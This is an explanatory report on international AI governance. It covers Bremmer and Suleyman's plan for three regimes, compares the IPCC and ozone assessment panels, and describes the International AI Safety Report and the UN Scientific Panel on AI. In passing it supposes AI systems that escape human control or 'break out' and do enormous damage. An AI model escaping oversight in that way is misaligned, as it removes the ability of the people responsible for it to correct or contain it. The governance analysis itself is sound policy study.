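# Separate International Regimes for AI: Scientific Assessment, Arms Race Prevention and Economic Disruption

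## The proposal for three separate regimes

In August 2023, *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, proposed dividing the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) among at least three regimes. A regime is the set of rules, procedures and bodies through which states handle a shared problem, such as the spread of nuclear weapons or the stability of banks. One AI regime would establish facts and advise governments on risks, one would prevent an arms race, and one would manage the disruption AI causes. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist who heads the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and at the time ran another AI company, Inflection AI.

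Governments had just begun to treat AI as a diplomatic matter. In May 2023 the Group of Seven industrial democracies opened the Hiroshima AI process, a forum for aligning their rules. In June the European Parliament passed a draft of the European Union's AI Act, and in July the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global AI watchdog. Bremmer and Suleyman judged the European and British efforts inadequate, partly because neither tried to govern AI worldwide.

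Their case for going further starts from how easily AI spreads. Meta's language model Llama-1 leaked onto the internet within days of its release in March 2023, and open-source teams had matched OpenAI's GPT-3, then three years old, with models less than one-sixtieth of its size. By the article's figures, the computation used to train frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, had grown tenfold every year for a decade. Outside China, a handful of private companies controlled nearly all frontier development. The US and Chinese governments each feared the other's lead more than the technology, so neither had much reason to slow down.

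Some regimes rest on a treaty, which binds the states that join it under international law. Others rest on a voluntary body, whose members choose to follow common standards. Treaties take time because states have to negotiate and ratify them. Chatham House, the London policy institute, points to institutional protocols that can start working without waiting for consensus between states, such as the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a voluntary body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators that looks for weaknesses in the world financial system. Bremmer and Suleyman borrowed from both kinds of regime.

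### Three bodies and their models

The fact-finding regime is modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published climate research for governments. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), a one-page summary of the plan, proposes that the United Nations convene an Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The panel would report regularly on the state of AI, assess its risks, forecast scenarios and consider technical policy solutions, so that negotiators would at least be arguing from the same facts.

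The panel's method for getting those facts is less settled than the comparison with climate science suggests. In *Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on the Race to Regulate AI* (Amanpour and Company, 2023), a television interview from the day the article appeared, Suleyman described a body with access to all the largest commercial and academic laboratories. It would probe and audit their models, examine the training data, and tell other developers about the weaknesses it found. Two months later, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed a narrower panel that would do no fundamental research and make no policy proposals. It would ask which models exist, what they can do, who deploys them and where they might be in three years. If companies refused full access, it would compile whatever was public.

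Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), including Bremmer, Schmidt and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, formally proposed the narrower version that same month in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Their panel would have no regulatory or policymaking authority, would protect companies' intellectual property and would cover only safety and security. It would leave direct research to a network of safety institutes. These limits make the panel cheaper and easier to create, and presumably easier for companies to trust. But unlike an auditor, a panel that reviews other people's evidence mostly cannot find what a company has not disclosed. This body has come furthest of the three. The Manila Times' *The need for AI governance more urgent than ever* (2026) reported that a 40-expert scientific panel on AI, convened by the UN, held its first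 meeting in March 2026.

Bremmer and Suleyman drew on the Cold War for their proposal to prevent an AI arms race. As Eurasia Group describes it, the United States, China and their largest technology companies would set up a monitoring and verification regime to check each other's compliance. The regime would cover the most important physical inputs to AI, chiefly advanced semiconductors and data centres, and a third party might propose and police the guardrails.

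This regime is meant both to restrain the two powers themselves and to keep dangerous systems out of everyone else's hands, purposes the article does not distinguish. The authors saw better prospects for the second, because both governments want to preserve their own authority. Bremmer compared this in the interview to the interest Washington and Beijing share in stopping cryptocurrencies from displacing state money. But a common interest in denying a technology to criminals does not give either government a reason to limit its own programme. The article also does not name a limit that either would accept, whether on chips, training runs or what a model may do. *Beyond the Paradox*, a sympathetic reply from One World Trust, a British charity that works on global governance, called this part of the plan "somewhat nebulous", which seems fair.

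The remaining body, the Geotechnology Stability Board, takes its name and design from the Financial Stability Board. It would look for weaknesses that could let AI disrupt relations between states, and coordinate the response when something went wrong. Bremmer compared this to how governments responded to the 2008 financial crisis, when the United States and China belonged to the same financial institutions despite their differences. The board would also deal directly with the largest AI companies, much as financial authorities deal with banks whose failure would endanger the whole system.

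The board's most striking power would be over open-source AI models, which anyone can download and run. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, Bremmer and Suleyman wanted the board to be able to take it down or direct national authorities to do so. A voluntary committee of officials does not automatically have this power, so the board would need more legal backing than the financial body it is modeled on. Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026) reports a similar demand in October 2026, when about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to track their failures.

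| | Scientific panel | Arms-control regime | Geotechnology Stability Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Regular assessments of capabilities and risks | Guardrails, with monitoring and verification | Warnings about weaknesses; coordinated crisis response |
| Members | Independent experts from many countries | The United States, China and their largest AI companies | Governments and regulators, with companies taking part |
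| Information needed | What models can do, their specifications, who deploys them | The whereabouts and use of advanced chips and data centres | Incidents, dangerous open models, weaknesses that cross borders |
| Decision rule | Expert judgement; no policy decisions in the later version | Agreement between the two powers | Open, apart from a final veto for states |
| Means of pressure | Credibility of the findings | Inspection, and a high cost of leaving | Removal of models, or orders to national authorities |

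The row on decision rules is partly inferred, because the proposal does not specify voting procedures for any of the three bodies. The bodies also differ most on these rules. Experts can settle a disputed finding on the evidence, but their vote will not make a government open its data centres to a rival.

### Technoprudentialism and the five principles

Bremmer and Suleyman called their general approach technoprudentialism. The word adapts "macroprudential", which in financial regulation describes policies that protect the financial system as a whole rather than one bank at a time. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) defines it as finding and reducing systemic risks from AI and similar technologies before they materialise, without stifling innovation. It also argues, much more boldly, that macroprudential bodies work largely above ordinary politics because everyone recognises financial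 stability as a vital public good, and that technoprudential bodies would sit above geopolitics in the same way.

That claim is hard to square with the proposal's own diagnosis that the American and Chinese governments each see AI as a contest with one winner. Financial stability is different because a banking collapse usually hurts both sides. Bremmer said in the interview that it would probably take some AI crises before the two countries saw how much they had to cooperate. Three years later, *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (Bremmer, 2026) described them as apparently heading toward confrontation.

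Five principles were to guide all the regimes, and Eurasia Group's *5 Principles for AI Governance* (2023) gives a reason for each. Governance should be precautionary, because some harms may be irreversible and rules made afterwards may come too late. The *Foreign Affairs* version shifts the burden of proof to developers, who have to show that a system is safe above some reasonable threshold. Governance should be agile, because public institutions become rigid while the technology keeps changing. It should be inclusive, because governments neither fully understand AI nor control it, and have to involve companies, researchers and civil society. The other two principles, targeted and impermeable, determine the plan's overall structure and are in tension with each other.

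The argument for having several bodies is that AI governance must be targeted. AI is a general-purpose technology, so its dangers have little in common. A tool that works against disinformation will not work against a system that escapes human control. The best point to intervene also varies, and may be where a company collects data or where a manufacturer sells advanced chips. In *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Bremmer and Suleyman contrasted AI governance with climate policy, which has many possible routes but one overriding objective, and concluded that a single governance regime could not address the various sources of AI risk.

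Different risks need different tools, but this does not quite show that they need separate regimes, because one agency can hold many tools, as a national food or medicines regulator does. The argument also has to show that the tasks call for incompatible kinds of organisation. The proposal comes close to this by giving each regime its own mandate, levers and participants. A scientific panel loses its value if the governments it advises can dictate its findings, whereas a verification regime works only if those same governments bind themselves to it. Scholars of international institutions have long disagreed about whether such differences outweigh the difficulty of coordinating several bodies.

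"Impermeable" means without gaps. A country that stays outside a climate agreement weakens it roughly in proportion to that country's emissions. Bremmer and Suleyman argued that AI safety instead depends on the weakest participant, because one "breakout" model could do enormous damage wherever it came from. If they are right, every state and every relevant company must take part, and oversight must cover the whole supply chain, from chip factories to final users. Joining should be easy enough to compel participation, and leaving should have consequences serious enough to deter it.

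The premise holds much better for some AI risks than for others. A freely copied model that helps people make a biological weapon threatens even countries that never approved it. A biased hiring system mostly harms applicants where employers use it, so rules covering half the world's employers would prevent roughly half the harm. Universal membership is therefore a reasonable requirement for the most dangerous capabilities but an unnecessarily strict one for many other risks, which is roughly what the word "targeted" implies.

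Three bodies with different members might also leave gaps between them. The arms-control regime in Eurasia Group's summary has two member states, although the *Foreign Affairs* article says each regime must operate universally. One World Trust was surprised that the proposal omitted an overarching convention, and cited the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the UN climate convention as precedents. It also asked about Russia and outliers such as North Korea.

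### Two readings of "managing the disruptive forces"

The article's introduction gives its last regime the job of "managing the disruptive forces" of AI. Readers could easily take this to include lost jobs, shrinking tax revenue and markets dominated by a few firms. The article offers some support for that reading, as it opens with an imagined 2035 in which white-collar workers lose their jobs en masse and later lists the destruction of millions of jobs among AI's possible harms.

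But the article's detailed description of the regime is of a board for AI-related crises and geopolitical stability. Bremmer confirmed this in his summary for GZERO Media, *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, which applies the phrase directly to the Geotechnology Stability Board. None of the three mandates mentions unemployment, taxation or competition policy. The article calls for "at least" three regimes, which leaves room for an economic one, but it does not design one.

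Crisis response and economic management are different enough to need separate treatment. A crisis board has to spot a dangerous event and act on it quickly, using the powers of regulators. Economic management takes years and works through taxes, benefits, labour law and trade rules, which finance ministries and parliaments guard closely. A board that is very good at handling a rogue model may not have useful advice on wages, and much of economic management may need no international body at all.

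### Borrowing from arms control while doubting it

Bremmer and Suleyman had doubts about the nuclear arms control analogy behind their second regime. Advocates of international AI agreements tend to cite it, they wrote, but the comparison "looks ever more out of date". AI systems are far easier to develop, steal and copy than warheads, and private companies hold them. Governments might control the chips needed to train an advanced model, but they could do little to stop the finished model from spreading, because running it takes far fewer chips. Bremmer also said on television that, for practical purposes, only governments could ever get hold of a nuclear weapon. In December 2023 the two told the IMF's readers that monitoring and verification would be even more challenging for AI than they had been for nuclear arms.

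The same *Foreign Affairs* article still proposes to apply monitoring and verification from arms control to semiconductors and data centres. Its objection to arms control concerns finished models, which are files, while this proposal concerns the hardware used to make them, which inspectors can count. Checks on chips could slow the arrival of new frontier models and give each government some information about what the other was building, but they could not recall a model that had already leaked. The stability board would have the power to remove leaked models, but removal works only until people have saved enough copies elsewhere, which Llama-1 suggests can happen quickly.

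Bremmer answered the sceptics mainly by arguing that there was no alternative. He said the Americans and the Soviets had far less in common than the United States and China do, yet still agreed to limit nuclear weapons. The precedent shows that enmity alone does not rule out an agreement, but it offers little evidence about whether either side could verify compliance with one on AI.

### The companies' seat

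Most unusually, the plan says technology companies should attend international summits and, in the article's words, be "signatories to any agreements on AI", though without the rights and privileges of states. The reasoning is that companies know what their models can do, and that rules made without them may rest on a misunderstanding or come too late. Bremmer told an interviewer that governments and companies would have to govern together, but that he did not know whether this meant companies signing treaties.

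Suleyman had an obvious stake in the answer. The article disclosed that he led Inflection AI, one of seven developers that had made voluntary safety pledges that July. It also warned against regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests, and called for binding law on top of the pledges. Suleyman wanted obligations as well as privileges, and in September 2023 he was urging governments to license powerful AI systems, as Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reported. Still, licences and proofs of safety cost a large company proportionately less than a small one. One World Trust accepted placing the burden of proof on developers even if this raised entry barriers that favoured big technology firms, but it feared that a role in governance would give the companies undue influence.

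Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI division. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* reports that he told employees in October 2026 that Microsoft had a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reports that the following month he was calling AI that improves AI a dangerous capability while his company raced toward the frontier. His warning may be sincere, and it agrees with what he wrote in 2023, but it also illustrates why a company that knows about the danger won't necessarily hold back.

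As a safeguard, the article says that states "should always retain final veto power over policy decisions". It does not say whether one state could use that veto alone. If the United States or China could do so, the stability board could not remove a model that either government wanted to keep available.

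## How climate and ozone panels turn research into agreed findings

The IPCC is the model for the proposed fact-finding regime. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded it in 1988, and it has 195 member states. In its scientific assessments, appointed experts tell governments what research shows, how certain the findings are and where they conflict. Governments then go through the summary with the scientists and agree on its wording. A smaller set of panels advises the members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Those panels work differently, and the treaty has achieved a good deal more.

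### One climate report from outline to approval

The IPCC's three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways of limiting it. The first group's contribution to the Sixth Assessment Report, published in August 2021, is a fairly typical example of the process.

Governments are involved from the start. Under the IPCC's procedural rules (2013), a scoping meeting of experts drafts an outline. The member states then decide whether to produce the report and settle its scope, schedule and budget. They agreed the outline of the Sixth Assessment Report in September 2017. Authors can treat the topics in an outline as they see fit, but the outline can exclude a topic. *Governmental approval*, a study of the states' role, describes governments opposing terms such as "fossil fuel", in some cases because oil producers wanted to draw attention away from the main causes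 of warming.

Governments and accredited observer organisations then nominate authors. The working group's bureau, a committee of experts elected by the governments, chooses among the nominees and must aim for a mix of scientific views, regions, genders and levels of experience. The 2021 report had 234 unpaid authors from 66 countries, according to the Climate Service Center's *IPCC made easy* (2023). The IPCC says that 41 per cent of the experts it selected came from developing countries and economies in transition, and that 63 per cent were new to the process.

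The WG1 contribution to the AR6 assessed more than 14,000 publications. Chavelli, in *Review of the references of the WG1 contribution to the AR6*, counted 13,487 different references in its chapters, and Carbon Brief's *Guest post* on the same data estimated that only 11 of them were in a language other than English. A panel that reviews published work will reflect the gaps in that work, even if its membership is carefully balanced.

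IPCC drafts go through three rounds of comment. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Experts and governments both review the second, and governments then comment in writing on the final draft of the summary. For the 2021 report, the IPCC recorded 78,007 comments from 1,891 experts and 47 governments, or about 330 comments for every author. The first round drew 23,462, the second 51,387 and the third 3,158. The panel publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies once the report is final, so anyone can see which objections the authors rejected.

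Finally, government delegates meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. They only "accept" the full chapters, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but haven't debated each sentence. The chapters' lead authors advise on whether a reworded line still agrees with the underlying science. After acceptance, authors may also alter a chapter to make it consistent with the approved summary, provided they list the changes in writing. This is a reasonable way to avoid contradictions, but it means that wording negotiated by governments can lead to changes in the scientific chapters.

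The process took nearly four years from agreed outline to approval. A full set of reports appears every five to seven years, and the workload is growing. The *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023) found that between the fourth and sixth assessments, the climate literature grew by more than 500 per cent and review comments by 260 per cent, while the average author team grew by only 140 per cent.

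### Words with fixed meanings

Hundreds of authors writing separately will use a word like "probably" in hundreds of ways. The IPCC deals with this through calibrated language, a small vocabulary with set definitions. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, separated two things that ordinary speech runs together. Likelihood is a probability, and its terms correspond to numbers:

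| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". It expresses how good the evidence is and how far the experts agree about it, and is not a probability. Authors have to explain in the chapter how they reached each judgement.

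Estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed there, show how likelihood and confidence ratings work together. The 2021 report gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, with high confidence. "Likely" means at least a two-in-three chance that the true value lies in the range. The very likely range, which carries at least a nine-in-ten chance, was 2 to 5°C. The report gave the lower end of that range high confidence but the upper end only medium confidence, which showed readers that the evidence against very strong warming was weaker. The previous assessment had given a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. Because "likely" meant the same in both reports, readers could tell that the uncertainty had halved.

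The scheme works less well for disastrous outcomes. It labels an event with a 30 per cent chance "unlikely", but most people would not use that word if the event were their house burning down. Mastrandrea and colleagues knew that readers interpret such words differently depending on what is at stake, and urged authors to report improbable but severe outcomes separately, with numbers where possible. They also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that members write down their own estimates before discussing them.

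### What government approval buys, and what it costs

Once governments have adopted a summary, its findings count as a factual basis that all of them recognise, according to the German news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026). A delegation that has approved a finding cannot easily dismiss it as foreign propaganda later, although it can still argue about what follows from it. The Reuters report *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) attributes the IPCC's influence with governments to this approval and to the number of experts involved. It also credits IPCC findings with contributing to the 2015 Paris Agreement's aim of trying to limit warming to 1.5°C.

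One drawback of government approval is that it can weaken a report's summary. In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on limiting emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had co-led the chapter on international cooperation, wrote in an open letter to the organisers that delegates passed the section on his subject only after everything that made any government uncomfortable was removed, which was almost three-quarters of the text. Delegates also removed charts that grouped countries by income and clearly showed how much of the recent growth in emissions came from middle-income countries. The chapters kept this material, but few ministers read them. Ministers' speeches and the press take sentences and figures from the summary, as *Politics of approval* points out.

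Governments can also delay a report they cannot rewrite. Since January 2024 they have been unable to agree when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment, a decision that a working group leader told Reuters usually takes minutes. They disagree over whether all three should appear before late 2028, when governments are due to take stock of progress under the Paris Agreement. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes a sixth failure to agree, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, which the panel's chair, Jim Skea, called a "profound disappointment". By then the proposed dates were months apart. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists four options, under which the last report would appear between September 2028 and July 2029.

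India, Kenya, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia want more time, and say that a rushed process shuts out scientists from poorer countries, who do this unpaid work alongside their ordinary jobs. Critics see this as a stalling tactic and note that many of the countries asking for delay produce oil. The complaint about haste is partly justified, because the panel chose its new authors only in August 2025. The earliest option would give them less than three years for the first report, whereas its 2021 predecessor took about three and a half, including the pandemic. But governments that want a better report and governments that want to delay it both ask for more time, and under a consensus rule any of them can block a decision.

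The United States, the panel's largest funder, left in January 2026, and the remaining members could not agree a budget in Addis Ababa either. At a resumed meeting in December they approved money for 2027 and put off the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the panel's upbeat announcement of the outcome "misleading".

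### The glacier error and the 2010 review

Errors can still get through four years of drafting and three rounds of review. The IPCC's 2007 assessment stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong. Reviewers had questioned the claim, but it stayed in. It was in a regional chapter, not the summary, so the delegates never reviewed it line by line.

After the error became public, the UN Secretary-General and the panel's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, for an independent review. A twelve-member committee under Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton University, produced the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010). It examined how the panel worked, not whether its science was right, as PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) noted. A Dutch government agency had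 already concluded that the key findings of the panel's assessment stood.

The committee thought the organisation had outgrown its management. It recommended an executive committee that could act between the yearly meetings of governments, a plan for responding quickly to mistakes, openness about how the panel chose authors and literature, and consistent descriptions of uncertainty across the working groups. Much of this happened. The guidance on calibrated language took up the last recommendation, the IPCC (2011) revised its procedures at a session in Kampala, and its rules now include a protocol for correcting errors. A new panel can perhaps learn from how one bad paragraph among thousands of pages led people to question the whole institution, which had no quick way to respond.

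### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and other substances whose chlorine or bromine destroys ozone high in the atmosphere. The original 1987 text required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. But it also required members to reconsider the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review.

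Three panels now do this work. One assesses the state of the ozone layer, a second the effects of its loss on health and ecosystems, and a third the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. A scientific assessment involves a few hundred authors, contributors and reviewers. Governments may request particular topics, but they do not negotiate the text, and the scientists settle the summary themselves. The technology panel draws many of its members from industry, because the people who know whether a factory can do without a solvent tend to work for companies that use it. This creates a conflict of interest, which the treaty's members have accepted in order to get that knowledge.

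The tightening of the treaty in 1990 shows how this process worked. The first scientific assessment, in 1989, calculated that even if every country obeyed the treaty as written, chlorine in the air would at least double over the next century and the Antarctic ozone hole would persist. The air then contained about three parts per billion of chlorine, up from roughly two before the hole appeared. To close the hole, countries would have to eliminate CFCs and several related chemicals. In the same year, the technology reviewers judged that industry could cut the controlled CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000.

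Governments met in London in June 1990 and replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. Two years later, in Copenhagen, they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. They could move quickly because an adjustment to the controls on a chemical already on the treaty's list binds every member about six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country must ratify. Chlorine in the upper atmosphere peaked in the 1990s and has been falling since. In its 2022 assessment, the panel expected ozone over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 level by around 2066.

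The scientists' calculation was useful to the negotiators because it showed whether the existing limit was enough, in a unit they could regulate. The IPCC more often describes a range of futures and leaves governments to argue about which one they are willing to pay for.

### Whether the findings changed policy

In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC calculated that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall immediately by more than 60 per cent to hold the gas's concentration steady. The UN General Assembly opened treaty negotiations that December, and governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992. That speed suggests the report influenced what governments discussed. However, the convention contained no binding cuts, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60 per cent. bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), an opinion article by a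 veteran of the IPCC process, cites UNEP's latest estimate that current national pledges, even if countries kept them in full, would allow about 2.6°C of warming this century.

One explanation is that scientific advice matters much less than the cost of acting on it. Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta argued in 1994 that a state's position in environmental negotiations depends mostly on how badly the damage would hurt it and how expensive prevention would be. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied similar reasoning to the Montreal Protocol and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. American officials had estimated that complying with the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits in the trillions, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths, so it would have been worthwhile even if the United States had acted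 alone. For the United States, the Kyoto Protocol meant high costs and uncertain gains. Replacing CFCs also required new chemicals and equipment in a few industries with few producers, whereas almost everything in a modern economy used fossil fuels.

This account is persuasive about the size of the difference, which is too large to explain by climate science being less convincing than ozone science. It is less persuasive when it treats interests as fixed. In early March 1988 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, told American senators that it saw no case for drastic cuts. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had thinned over the populated northern latitudes as well as over Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company had a commercial motive too, since it was working on substitutes it could sell, but the findings had changed its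 interests. These cases suggest that an assessment can show governments and companies that they have a problem, and sometimes how large a response it needs, but has little power to make them pay for an expensive response.

### Conditions a new panel would need

The two records suggest four conditions under which an assessment is useful, and each can be checked for AI.

The IPCC relies partly on a large open literature. It can work without laboratories or inspectors because thousands of independent researchers publish their methods and results, and anyone can challenge the panel's reading of them. An AI panel could work the same way only to the extent that outsiders can find and replicate what governments need to know about frontier models.

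The subject also has to be measurable in units that people on different sides accept. Chlorine in parts per billion and degrees of warming meant the same thing in Washington and Moscow. Calibrated language depends on this too, because a probability is only informative if everyone knows what event it refers to. "Likely to become dangerously capable" lacks the clear meaning of "likely to reach 2°C" until someone defines the capability and a way of detecting it.

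Taking four years to draft a climate report did little harm, because the physics stayed the same and new data mostly narrowed the ranges. An AI report that took as long would describe systems that nobody used any more. A new panel could publish more often, but it would have to give up some of the review and negotiation that make an IPCC summary hard to disown. It is unclear how much of that authority would survive in a process that takes months.

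The last condition is that negotiators are waiting for the findings. The ozone panels reported to governments that had already promised to reconsider their limits on a fixed date and could tighten them without a new treaty. The IPCC's findings had the most visible effect when talks were about to open, as in 1990, and its members are now arguing over a few months' difference in timing because of a deadline in 2028. For AI, this means asking which body has to make which decision, by when, and whether it has agreed in advance to look at the evidence first.

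## The scientific panels that now assess AI

Two international groups of experts now assess AI for governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which began with the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its second edition came out in February 2026. The other is the UN Scientific Panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

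Proposals for an "IPCC for AI" date back to at least December 2018, when Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. By the time it started work in 2020, it had become the Global Partnership on AI, with 15 founding members, far fewer than the IPCC has. In 2023, Suleyman and Schmidt published their version of the idea, and Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI. In September 2024, that body recommended a scientific panel and a separate policy dialogue, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). UN member states committed to both that same month in the Global Digital Compact.

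### Who writes the two assessments

The British government commissioned Bengio to lead the Safety Report. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*. Thirty nations nominated advisers for that edition, as did the UN, the European Union and the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich democracies, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) puts the number of nations at 29 for the second edition. The advisers counsel the chair, but the experts who write the report decide what goes in it.

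The UN panel has fewer authors, and they are appointed more formally. The United Nations (2026) counted more than 2,600 candidates for the panel's 40 seats. After an open call, the Secretary-General recommended a list of candidates, and the General Assembly voted on it.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
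| Subject | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Authors | Over 100 experts under one chair | 40 members serving three years in a personal capacity |
| Money and staff | British government commission; secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary contributions; secretariat drawn from UN staff |
| Review | International advisory panel counsels the chair | Discussion among the members; wider outside consultation to follow |
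| Role of governments | Nominate advisers | Appoint members and hear updates up to twice a year |
| Cycle | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with two updates between | One report a year, plus thematic briefs |

Neither assessment goes through the line-by-line government approval that the IPCC requires. This spares both reports the kind of cuts that Stavins described in Berlin, but it also means that no government has accepted the findings. A minister who dislikes a paragraph can call it the opinion of some experts. In this respect both are closer to the ozone assessments, except that their findings don't feed into a treaty review.

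Both also depend on a narrow group of funders. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says it could not have done its work without contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic foundation. Fudan University observes that rich countries and a few foundations still pay for many bodies meant to serve the Global South. The Safety Report is more exposed because a change of policy by the British government alone could presumably end it.

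### What the UN resolution allows

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution created both the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting at which the panel presents its findings. It also sets three limits on the panel's work.

The panel synthesises and analyses existing research. It has no power to test a model, demand documents or question a company.

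Its annual report must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". At the launch, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the work and "pollute our ability to provide the scientific evidence", according to a UN transcript. Ressa added that leaving out prescriptions made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

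In practice, scientific assessment is hard to separate from policy recommendation, because it is difficult to describe which safeguards work without implying that someone should use them. The UN panel writes that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, which is in effect a policy recommendation. It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous dialogue between developers, states and scientists, which is awkward because the UN created the panel. The Safety Report has a similar difficulty. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) says the report makes no specific policy recommendations, yet IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* summarises the 2026 edition as recommending several layers of risk management.

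The resolution's final limit excludes military AI, and negotiators broadened this exclusion over successive revisions. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact. The third revision applied it to the resolution itself. The fourth revision, dated 17 July 2025, extended it to all the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and that wording remained in the final text.

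The panel therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. The boundary is hard to draw for a technology with both civilian and military uses. For example, the panel discusses Anthropic's Mythos model, which found a 27-year-old flaw in a widely trusted operating system, but an army could use the same ability. Negotiators of the arms-control regime that Bremmer and Suleyman proposed would need another source for most of their facts.

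### The vote on the members

The United States let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, but it requested a vote on the panel's members in February 2026. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

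The American delegate invoked sovereignty and called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The UN's account of the meeting gives no reason for Paraguay's vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia, saying the expert had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a large state-owned bank.

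The American objection is weak as a description of the panel, because a body that may only summarise research cannot regulate anything. It is stronger against the political use of the panel's work. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres introduced the report by telling governments "Do not wait", and warned that people would have less say the longer AI advanced without shared rules. He then left the co-chairs to present the findings, out of respect for their independence. A government that opposes such rules could still reasonably conclude that the findings were presented as part of a campaign for them.

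Two Americans nevertheless sit on the panel, as do two Chinese members. The resolution allows no more than two members of any nationality, and the 40 members come from 37 countries.

### What the panel found in July 2026

The members first met in March 2026 and held a three-day plenary and more than 60 online meetings. Ressa said they wrote the report in about a month and a half, using figures through May. The report covers seven areas.

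| Area | Main finding | An example from the report |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and its direction | Capabilities are improving fast, perhaps faster than before, while testing and oversight lag behind | Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Tools built for one task bring measurable gains where trained people and services can support them | AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, within an existing care network |
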